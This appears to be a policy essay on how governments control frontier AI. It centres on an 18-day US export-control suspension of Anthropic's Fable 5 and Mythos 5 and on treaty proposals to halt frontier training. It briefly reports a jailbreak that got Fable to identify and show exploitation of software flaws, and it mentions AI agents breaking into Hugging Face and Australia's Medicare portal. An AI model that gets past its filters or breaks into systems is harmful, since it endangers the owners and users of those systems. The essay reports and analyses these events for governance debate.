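Anthropic had just released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for the general public and had filters that blocked dangerous requests. Mythos had some of those filters removed, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find flaws in their own software. According to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had access. Many ran essential services such as energy, water and hospitals.

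Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to get around Fable's filters. This jailbreak made the model identify software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He says the jailbreak enabled the use of a cyber weapon. Anthropic says the technique was narrow and exposed only minor, known flaws.

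Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It ordered the company, effective immediately, to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

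Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The statement says that officials gave the company only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It adds that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also argues that nobody can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak, so applying the government's standard to every lab would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted the process to be set by statute and based on technical facts.

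An independent assessor could have examined the factual question of how far the jailbreak went beyond what other models could do, but the procedure the government chose did not provide for an assessor.

### Is using a model an export?

The government relied on export-control law, which Congress wrote mainly for goods, software and technical know-how. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

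Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns exports for military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This provision fits the order better, but it leaves open whether someone who types a question into Fable has received an export.

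Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" requires a "release" of the technology. An employee who handles a model's weights probably receives such a release, but an ordinary user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

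Commerce could reply that access gives away more than it seems to. A rival lab can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). The essay has a good answer, which is that engineers can also work backwards, with difficulty, from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules still exclude finished programs from deemed exports.

Rozenshtein is more open to the government's position. He suggests that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. But the letter imposed a licence requirement on the models and did not identify any dangerous outputs. He notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover such access.

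A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which gave the courts little time to settle the question. The government can use this power quickly, but it remains legally uncertain, and another company might challenge it rather than comply.

### How the controls ended

The Commerce Department first relaxed the order on 26 June, when Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Anthropic to restore Mythos to trusted cyber defenders (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The list of approved defenders included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies but none of the foreign organisations that had used Mythos. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

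Anthropic had by then worked with the government to train a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, according to ETV Bharat. It also promised to let officials test future models before release, to share information about jailbreaks and to assign staff to joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

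The government thus obtained a specific repair in less than three weeks, faster than anything the voluntary pledges in the White House Accord have produced. Yet most of what it gained was more promises. None of them applied to other labs, and no statute defined when officials could use the same power again. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government did ask OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. According to the Cairo Review, several AI executives now believe officials expect early access to every major model, regardless of the law.

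### The reaction abroad

Foreign governments learned that an official in Washington could remove a product their hospitals and power companies relied on. Leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Évian, France, five days after the order. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called the measure "strictly nationalist", according to Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA* (2026). He also warned that American companies would suffer if their government could switch off their products overnight. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their infrastructure.

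Several delegations discussed a "trusted partner" status with Lutnick that would have let approved countries and companies keep their access. The summit ended without an agreement, Clubic reports. More than 120 specialists signed an open letter against the order. Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Aidan Gomez of Cohere used the occasion to argue that countries should control their own supply of AI. Their companies would gain from this, but the order was itself evidence for their argument.

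### What each host does now

The June order was an exception to how the United States normally treats AI companies. The regimes below differ mainly in whether officials can stop a release without relying on a law meant for something else.

| Government | Main rules for frontier models | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release | No general power; Commerce used export controls in June 2026 |
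| California and New York | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | None; fines after a breach |
| China | Security assessment and filing before public launch; content controls | Yes, for services to the public in China |
| European Union | Documentation for general-purpose models; risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable | Yes, on the EU market |
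| Britain | Voluntary testing; no frontier AI statute | No specific power |

The US government can adapt several older laws. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters. Federal agencies can also refuse to buy from a company. In September 2026, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The FTC could punish a lab for misleading customers but would struggle to use that power to control how fast models improve.

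In October President Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton can coordinate agencies that already have legal powers, but Trump cannot give him new powers without Congress. Since the midterm elections of 3 November, the main federal steps have also come from the executive branch, which tightened the chip rules and set deadlines for the Accord's signatories. Neither step requires an American lab to pass a safety test before it trains or releases a model.

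State legislatures have gone further. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Illinois has passed its own frontier-safety law. These laws create a public record that regulators and journalists can check, but a $1 million fine is unlikely to deter a company of Anthropic's size. The Justice Department may also challenge the laws in court, because Trump ordered it in December 2025 to form a task force to contest state AI laws.

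China has the most complete control over AI services before launch. Rules from 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion. The service's output must also respect "core socialist values". Further rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate human personality and companionship. These changed products before they took effect, as the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the date approached.

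However, the 2023 rules do not apply to research that a company does not release to the Chinese public, so a lab could train a dangerous model and use it internally without being subject to them. The government can intervene in other ways, including through its influence over computing power and state purchasing, but these are less transparent and depend on officials noticing the problem.

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore put pressure on an American lab, but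 it cannot stop the lab from training a model in the United States and selling it outside the EU.

Britain relies on its expertise in testing models. Its AI Security Institute helped to test Fable's safeguards before the June launch, alongside American officials and private evaluators. The institute has no statutory power to block a model, and a government update on AI in September listed no bill that would grant it. The same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. British testers can tell a lab what is wrong with its model, but the June order, which covered British nationals along with all other foreigners, showed that Britain did not control access.

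### The danger of political control

A government could use power over AI companies to punish opponents or increase its control over the public. The Anthropic case gives grounds for this worry because the company was already in a dispute with the Trump administration. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

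When the export order arrived four months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* finds it unclear why officials singled out Anthropic. The later request to OpenAI suggests that security concerns were at least part of the reason. But when the government acts through a private letter that states no standard, the public cannot tell whether it acted for security reasons or out of hostility to the company.

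It also gives companies a reason to keep officials happy. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in June, and Bove observes that the risk of another shutdown could have interfered with the sale. A company in that position might soften its criticism of the government or accept a military contract it would otherwise refuse.

Outright nationalisation would increase the danger. A government that owned the strongest models could use them to monitor citizens or manipulate voters without needing a company's consent. China's rules already combine safety with political control, because the regulator that checks a model for security problems also checks whether its answers are acceptable to the Communist Party.

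Supporters of state control reply that leaving control with companies also concentrates power. If Anthropic can veto a lawful military use, they argue, a few unelected executives are making defence policy. They are right that a legislature should set the limits on military use, but their argument can't justify overriding a company until Congress has set them.

A better reply is that a statute can limit the state as well as the labs. Amodei asked in June for a government power to block dangerous models, but he also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A law could publish the standard in advance, require an independent assessment and give the company a quick appeal to a court. Some evidence would have to stay secret, but courts already handle classified material. These protections would probably have exposed a weak case against Fable within days, and would have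 caused little delay if the case was strong. They would protect companies much less in a country like China, whose courts are not independent of the ruling party.

### Companies beyond a government's reach

The other main objection is that a government can only steer the companies within its jurisdiction. The American order kept Fable from users on every continent for 18 days, but it had no effect on Chinese models. The Cairo Review argues that such episodes make open-weight Chinese models more attractive to foreign buyers, since no official in Washington can switch them off. A safety measure could then push users towards models the American government cannot control. There are no figures showing that many customers switched in June, and the order's short duration probably limited the effect.

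National governments have some influence over foreign labs because they can control access to their markets and the supply of chips. These controls work best on companies that want to sell openly in the country, and do much less about a model whose weights are already on the internet.

A stronger reply relies on the American lead. If dangerous capabilities usually appear in American labs first, domestic rules will cover the riskiest models while nobody else has them. That could give software companies time to fix flaws before foreign labs build models that are equally good at hacking. This protection lasts only as long as the lead does, and the best Chinese model is already close behind Google's.

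### What one host can do alone

A government can set safety conditions for the labs on its territory without a foreign partner. It can require secure test environments, place inspectors inside companies and make the companies report break-ins to the victims. These measures would have addressed many of the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. They would also help other countries, since an agent contained in a San Francisco lab cannot break into a portal in Australia.

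A host can also decide who uses its companies' models, although the June order showed that doing so without warning will anger allies. It can influence the direction of research by paying for the systems it wants. It can tax its own companies and spend the money at home, or perhaps take shares in them. People in other countries would receive some of these gains only if the host chose to share them.

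The pace of AI development is the hardest thing for one government to steer alone. A host government can legally order its companies to slow down, but Cheng and Katzke predicted in 2024 that the United States would not do so without an international agreement that included China. A slowdown by China alone would achieve even less than one by the United States alone, because the most capable models are American. If the United States has a lead of several months, it can use some of that time for safety work without other countries' agreement. The longer delay that Amodei hopes for would probably require China to slow down as well.

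## The view that host governments can act together

A longer delay would need a deal between governments that distrust each other. Supporters of joint action think this is hard but possible. They point out that few states host frontier companies, so few would have to agree. Accidents and misuse of one state's AI can harm the others, so each would gain from the others' restraint. The most advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain, which gives governments a way to enforce a deal. Rival states have also limited dangerous technology before, including during the Cold War. These claims are largely true, but there is an objection to each that limits what it shows.

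### A small group of hosts

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, sets out one of the most detailed schemes for joint action in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He expects that international rules could focus on five to ten companies, and the concentration of compute supports this. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, while China had 231,000.

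But the number of host governments may grow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years. Scher and colleagues expect that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A deal that bound only the United States and China might last a couple of years.

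Belfield assumes that frontier models will keep getting more expensive to train. By 2030 a leading training run could need five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Few developers could then afford to build the newest models, but a given dangerous capability, such as helping to design a virus, would still become cheaper to reach each year. A deal among a few host governments would therefore cover most of the risk only for a limited time.

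### Harm that crosses borders

The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal showed that a lab's accident can harm a country with no say over the lab. Chinese experts also accept that AI risks cross borders. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led jointly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Cambridge, argues that no country can contain these risks alone or escape them. It cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, although part of that increase probably reflects greater press attention.

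Governments can face the same danger and still disagree about how serious it is. When they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, they had already seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No AI accident has caused comparable harm. Belfield replies that independent tests can supply the missing evidence, for example by measuring how much a model helps someone plan a biological attack. This works for models that already exist, but governments disagree most about future ones.

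Scher and colleagues add that a government need not fear human extinction to support a halt, because a halt would also reduce misuse and sudden unemployment. However, a government that worries mainly about those problems has less drastic remedies, such as filters on dangerous requests or support for people who lose their jobs. Shared exposure to accidents gives governments good reason to exchange warnings and test results, but less reason to stop building better models.

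### Control of the chips

Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, whereas many steps in making an advanced AI chip depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries. Controls could also be narrow, since the leading AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips. Buyers cannot easily stockpile them, because each generation goes out of date within a few years.

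One side holds all this leverage, which makes joint action difficult. The World Internet Conference attributes export controls to a "zero-sum game mindset" and says they have not effectively restricted the spread of AI. Chinese labs have come close to matching Google's best model despite four years of American controls, and these controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips.

Belfield answers that the controls already exist and both American parties support them, so an agreement that let countries earn access would be an improvement. He judged in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from having its own independent supply of chips. His answer is convincing for countries that will always import their chips, but less convincing for China, which has little reason to accept inspections in return for chips it expects to make itself.

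### Limits that rivals have accepted

Scher and colleagues collect examples of rivals that agreed to limits. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. In 1991, after nine years of intermittent talks, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deploy no more than 6,000 nuclear warheads each. A separate, later protocol banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before such weapons were in common use. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares a halt on AI to the defensive alliances that former enemies have sometimes formed against an urgent common threat.

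In all these cases governments gave up weapons, which they bought and controlled themselves, whereas AI is a commercial product that private companies sell to hundreds of millions of people. The best reply to this objection is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, whose inspectors visit private factories that make ordinary chemicals. It shows that rivals can open commercial plants to foreign inspectors. But the convention leaves those factories free to improve their products, while a limit on frontier AI would restrict the product itself. Such agreements can also fail, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Japan, for example, left the naval system in 1936.

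### The nuclear precedent

Both Belfield and Scher's group borrow heavily from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they can obtain nuclear technology for peaceful uses. The five states that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons but promised to negotiate on disarmament. The IAEA monitors nuclear sites with inspectors, more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals that reveal whether anyone has moved material.

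The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and most experts believe that fewer states have nuclear weapons because of it. It did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, or North Korea, which joined and then left. Governments also took more than a decade after founding the International Atomic Energy Agency to agree on the model for comprehensive inspections, which they did in the early 1970s.

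The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty differs from a limit on frontier AI most in whom it restricts. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their own arsenals under the treaty, which mainly restricted other countries. A limit on frontier AI would restrict the United States and China first, so a closer parallel is the 1991 agreement by the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their own warheads.

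Uranium is also a physical material, while a thief can copy a model's weights. Belfield would therefore have inspectors concentrate on training, which needs large and visible data centres. Inspecting training would not contain a dangerous model whose weights are already public. Nuclear weapons and AI may also differ in how much failure the world can survive. The world has lived with four additional nuclear states, but Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone.

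### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield wants governments to build four institutions in stages over years or decades. They would start with domestic regulation, with similar rules in each country for training runs above 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that. A company planning a larger run would notify the government and assess the risks beforehand, and in time it might need official approval. It would also have to protect the model from theft, let auditors check how it used its data centres, and submit the model to independent tests before release.

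An International AI Agency would then make the national rules consistent. It would set common standards, check that countries and companies followed them, and help members get access to AI. Belfield expects it to grow out of the government institutes that already test models. It could begin by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, and only later send inspectors to data centres. He thinks the agency would probably start without China, partly because the United States and its allies would fear Chinese spying.

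The third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would be the counterpart of the NPT. Its members would refuse to export large numbers of advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. They would first give each chip an identity number and record who owned it. A basic registry would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later, auditors would check the records at random, and manufacturers would add features that made smuggled chips easier to find or disable.

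Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. Belfield bases this on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost but the United States leads. The partnership would begin with one pilot model and expand if that went well. It could eventually have first claim on the best chips, and private labs would then have to join it or build smaller models. Allies would be consulted and could leave, but the US government would probably make the main decisions.

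Belfield compares this partnership with leaving development to private companies or to a single national project. He ranks it best for legitimacy and safety but worst for feasibility. That ranking looks right, because Anthropic's investors have just paid for a share in a fast-growing company and would resist making it part of a government programme.

His plan is mainly for American allies to act together. China would stay outside the partnership, and he considers a joint US-China project "neither feasible nor desirable". The partnership might offer China information and inspections only in the last stage, to show that it was not preparing an attack. An alliance with a long lead could slow down and test its models carefully, but one with a short lead would face the same pressure from Chinese labs as American companies do now.

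### How access to chips would reward joining

The Secure Chips Agreement most clearly rewards joining for countries that import their chips. Suppose Saudi Arabia wants 200,000 of the latest chips for a new data centre. Under the agreement, it would first have to pass a law requiring developers to report and assess large training runs. The International AI Agency would examine the law and how officials applied it. If the agency was satisfied, the exporting states would allow the sale.

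If inspectors later found a secret training run, the exporters would stop further sales. The data centre would keep working, but its chips would be outdated within a few years. Saudi Arabia could regain access to new chips by correcting the problem. Labs within each country would face the same incentive, because a lab that refused oversight could not get enough chips for a frontier run.

The American chip rule of November 2026 uses the same leverage, but a buyer cannot earn an exemption by regulating AI well. Belfield's agreement would give importing countries a reason to regulate, but he concedes that it would also encourage smuggling and more efficient training methods. Some governments would resent having others decide whether they could buy chips.

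### A draft agreement to halt the frontier

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. Its reason, given in *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

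The MIRI draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. That limit is a hundredth of the level at which Belfield's extra rules would begin, and training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute as it allows. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not retrain them on a large scale.

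To enforce the ban, governments would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At full speed, the 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A group hiding one small cluster would therefore need years to complete a forbidden run.

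The agreement would also ban research that made training much more efficient or produced better AI chips, because new methods would otherwise let people build dangerous models below the limit. Companies could still develop specialised systems for uses such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each would have a veto. Other members could join later. If a country or company tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Members could do this even to states that had never signed the agreement.

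The veto is a serious weakness because it makes the draft much less suited to policing the council's two leading members than to policing other countries. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the whole council's agreement, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one at home. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and on whistleblowers.

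The table compares what the two designs would require governments to give up.

| | Belfield's institutions | Scher and colleagues' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Freedom to allow frontier runs without notice, assessment and tests | All runs above 10^24 FLOP, possibly for decades |
| Chips | Sales to states that lack certified regulation | Private control of every cluster above 16 H100s |
| Research | Little, beyond security rules | Work on more efficient training and better AI chips |
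| Secrecy | Some information about large data centres | Training code and data, shown to foreign inspectors |
| National advantage | Allies accept American leadership | The United States gives up its lead |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would delay useful AI, hurt financial markets and give governments powers that they could abuse. They also say that the political will for it does not exist, a point repeated in the latest version, from July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). The proposal now includes a plan to start with transparency measures and build up in stages. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes an earlier text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which advised against taking smaller steps first.

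Waiting may make the agreement harder to enforce. The agreement mainly controls training, because in August 2025 it was not clear that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Its designers warned that it would need more intrusive controls on the use of models once AI could do a large part of AI research. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to do so, a halt would now have to cover how labs use their existing models as well as how they train new ones.

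### Could the other states build their own?

Governments outside the United States and China could also try to become hosts. Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, call the stronger of these countries "bridge powers". Adrien Abecassis is a different person from David Abecassis of MIRI.

They argue that such countries must otherwise either rely on American or Chinese models, which the supplier's government can cut off, or avoid those models and risk their economies and armed forces falling behind. The group published this argument in November 2025, seven months before the US government took Fable and Mythos offline, an episode that strongly supports their warning about being cut off. They propose instead that bridge powers pool their chips, researchers and data to build frontier models together.

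Governments could afford to train a single leading model. The group projects that a leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the computing cluster for it will cost $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028. The European Union has committed more than €20 billion and plans five large facilities with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together, these facilities would have more than twice as many chips as the October 2025 estimate for China, measured in H100 equivalents.

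Staying at the frontier would be much harder. The EU's commitment would pay for roughly one leading cluster in 2028, while American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. European hospitals, universities and businesses will also want the new chips. Abecassis and colleagues accept that bridge powers cannot match American spending soon, but hope better methods will make up the difference. DeepSeek and Mistral have shown that a lab can produce strong models for less money, but neither has overtaken the American leaders.

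The claim about talent is weaker than it sounds. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 either come from or work in a country other than the United States or China. A researcher who left India as a student and has spent twenty years in California counts towards the 87. The figure does not measure how many would move back, or how many know how to train a frontier model. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget for that task. A partnership might need only a few dozen of them, but it would have to outbid the richest companies in the world.

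Open-weight models offer a cheaper way to avoid a cut-off. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by three to more than six months. They expect security agencies to stop companies from publishing the weights of the most capable models, though Mistral and several Chinese labs were still releasing weights in 2026. Most bridge powers could probably get much of the security they want by running open-weight models on their own chips.

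Belfield sees a different problem with a project that excludes the United States. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply much of what it would need, but the three Asian countries depend on the United States for their defence. He thinks the possibility of such a project is more useful as a bargaining threat, which might persuade the US government to give its allies a real share in an American-led project. A third frontier project would also add another powerful lab that any global agreement would have to restrain.

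### Whether two governments should decide for everyone

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China alone could decide which AI systems anyone may train, at least until they admitted other members to the council. The two countries have about a fifth of the world's population. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement on the grounds that a small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. Other states could take part in some of the council's discussions. Taiwan might accept the rules without signing, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

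The World Internet Conference wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, with wider representation for countries that have little AI. This matches Chinese policy, and it would suit China to discuss AI in a body where many members dislike American export controls. But the case for wider representation does not depend on China's motives, because a country that never agreed to the rules could lose its supply of chips or, under the MIRI draft, have its data centres attacked.

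A UN body would be fairer but slower, and it could not order OpenAI or DeepSeek to stop a training run. The United States and China do not need the world's permission to restrain their own companies, and doing so would make other countries safer. They have much less right to deny chips to third countries or threaten them with force, and if they do either, they should have to offer those countries a vote and a share of the benefits in return.

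Belfield's proposed agency would have a duty to spread access to AI as well as check its safety, much as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy. He leaves open what poorer countries could demand in return for joining, but mentions one possibility, payment for the data that companies use to train their models. This would be similar to agreements that reward countries for sharing their plants and other genetic resources.

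## The view that rivalry prevents joint action

Sceptics of joint action make two separate claims. The first is that the American and Chinese governments will not accept limits on AI development. The second is that the United States should not accept such limits, because its lead over China is itself a safeguard. A person can believe either claim without the other. For example, someone who wants a treaty may still expect both governments to refuse it.

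### Why the two governments may refuse

Chatham House argues that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty. The institute says that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Both governments also think that the first country to build superintelligence could gain an advantage no rival could match. A government that believes this may accept a high risk of accidents to avoid coming second.

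American politicians often express this view. In September 2026 a group of Democrats asked Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, to delay a recess to pass AI safeguards. He replied that with rushed rules the United States "will lose the race to China", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Johnson was objecting to a domestic law that did not need China's consent, so rivalry can delay national regulation as well as treaties.

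Chinese officials also refuse to slow AI development. In a September essay, China's minister of state security named six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. But the Chinese government dismissed American calls for slower development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told CBS News that the Chinese government sees a slowdown as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance".

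These statements are good evidence that neither government would sign a strict treaty now, but weaker evidence about what they will do in the next few years. Chatham House itself expects that a crisis could produce serious AI governance once doing nothing becomes worse for leaders than coordinating. Trump's language has already changed. On 20 November, two months after the "sick conspiracy" post, he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (quoted in jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). The day before, he had told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). He seems willing to make arrangements with Xi but not to accept rules from an international body.

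### What Beijing asks for

Chinese officials do not deny that AI is dangerous. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But jacquesthibs notes that the article did not call for a slowdown, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

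Beijing wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while they continue to compete. Li Yan, who heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, described what this could mean in the Hong Kong outlet HK01. In her view, healthy competition has boundaries. Each country should rely on its own innovation and not cut the other's supply chain, and both should limit military uses, keep crisis channels open and agree on international rules that cap the intensity of competition. She suggests starting with reporting major incidents to each other and rehearsing extreme scenarios together.

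Her colleague Liu Chong proposes that the two governments first develop a common language for AI risk. The Korean news agency Newspim, which credits the South China Morning Post, reports that he thinks the technology changes too fast for fixed red lines. He wants shared criteria for deciding how much autonomy in an AI system is dangerous, which kinds of behaviour count as a security incident, and when growing risk should make developers slow or stop training. Neither country would have to share model parameters or adopt the other's industrial policy.

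Liu's last question leaves room for a slowdown under agreed conditions, even though Beijing rejects one now. The proposals also suit China. Li's rule about supply chains would end American chip controls, and Liu wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks because many of their best models are closed. American officials have reason to bargain over those requests, but shared definitions of an incident remain just as useful.

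Other specialists favour modest cooperation. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, wants practical cooperation alongside competition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown might be the wrong way to approach the Chinese government and its companies. She suggests sharing cybersecurity practices and working together to keep AI away from terrorists.

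Sheehan suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks from its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. This needs no trust between them, so it could continue even if relations were very bad. It would do little to slow AI development, because each government would still fear falling behind if it slowed its own labs.

### The argument from keeping a lead

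Amodei and Bessent both want the United States to stay ahead, but for different reasons. Amodei wants "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" so that companies in democracies have time to slow down safely. Bessent says the lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Amodei's argument requires American labs to use some of their lead for safety work, while Bessent's gives them a reason to keep developing AI as fast as they can. If the labs don't use their lead for safety work, it may still help against Chinese hackers, but it does nothing to prevent accidents in American labs.

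The best reason to want an American lead is that the country with the strongest AI might be able to dominate the others. People who fear an authoritarian government in that position could reasonably accept some extra risk of an accident to prevent it. But Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States, so it is unlikely to persuade them to accept second place. After Amodei's remark, China's Foreign Ministry complained that "narratives of threat" disrupted global AI governance.

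The events of 2026 also weaken the case for relying on a national lead. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal were American, and a larger lead over China would not have stopped them. Thorbecke (2026) observes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that American executives often blame China for the race, although they seem to compete most fiercely with one another. OpenAI has little time to spare if Anthropic is only weeks behind. An American law could relieve that pressure without an agreement with China, and Amodei has asked for such a law.

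### How far behind Chinese models are

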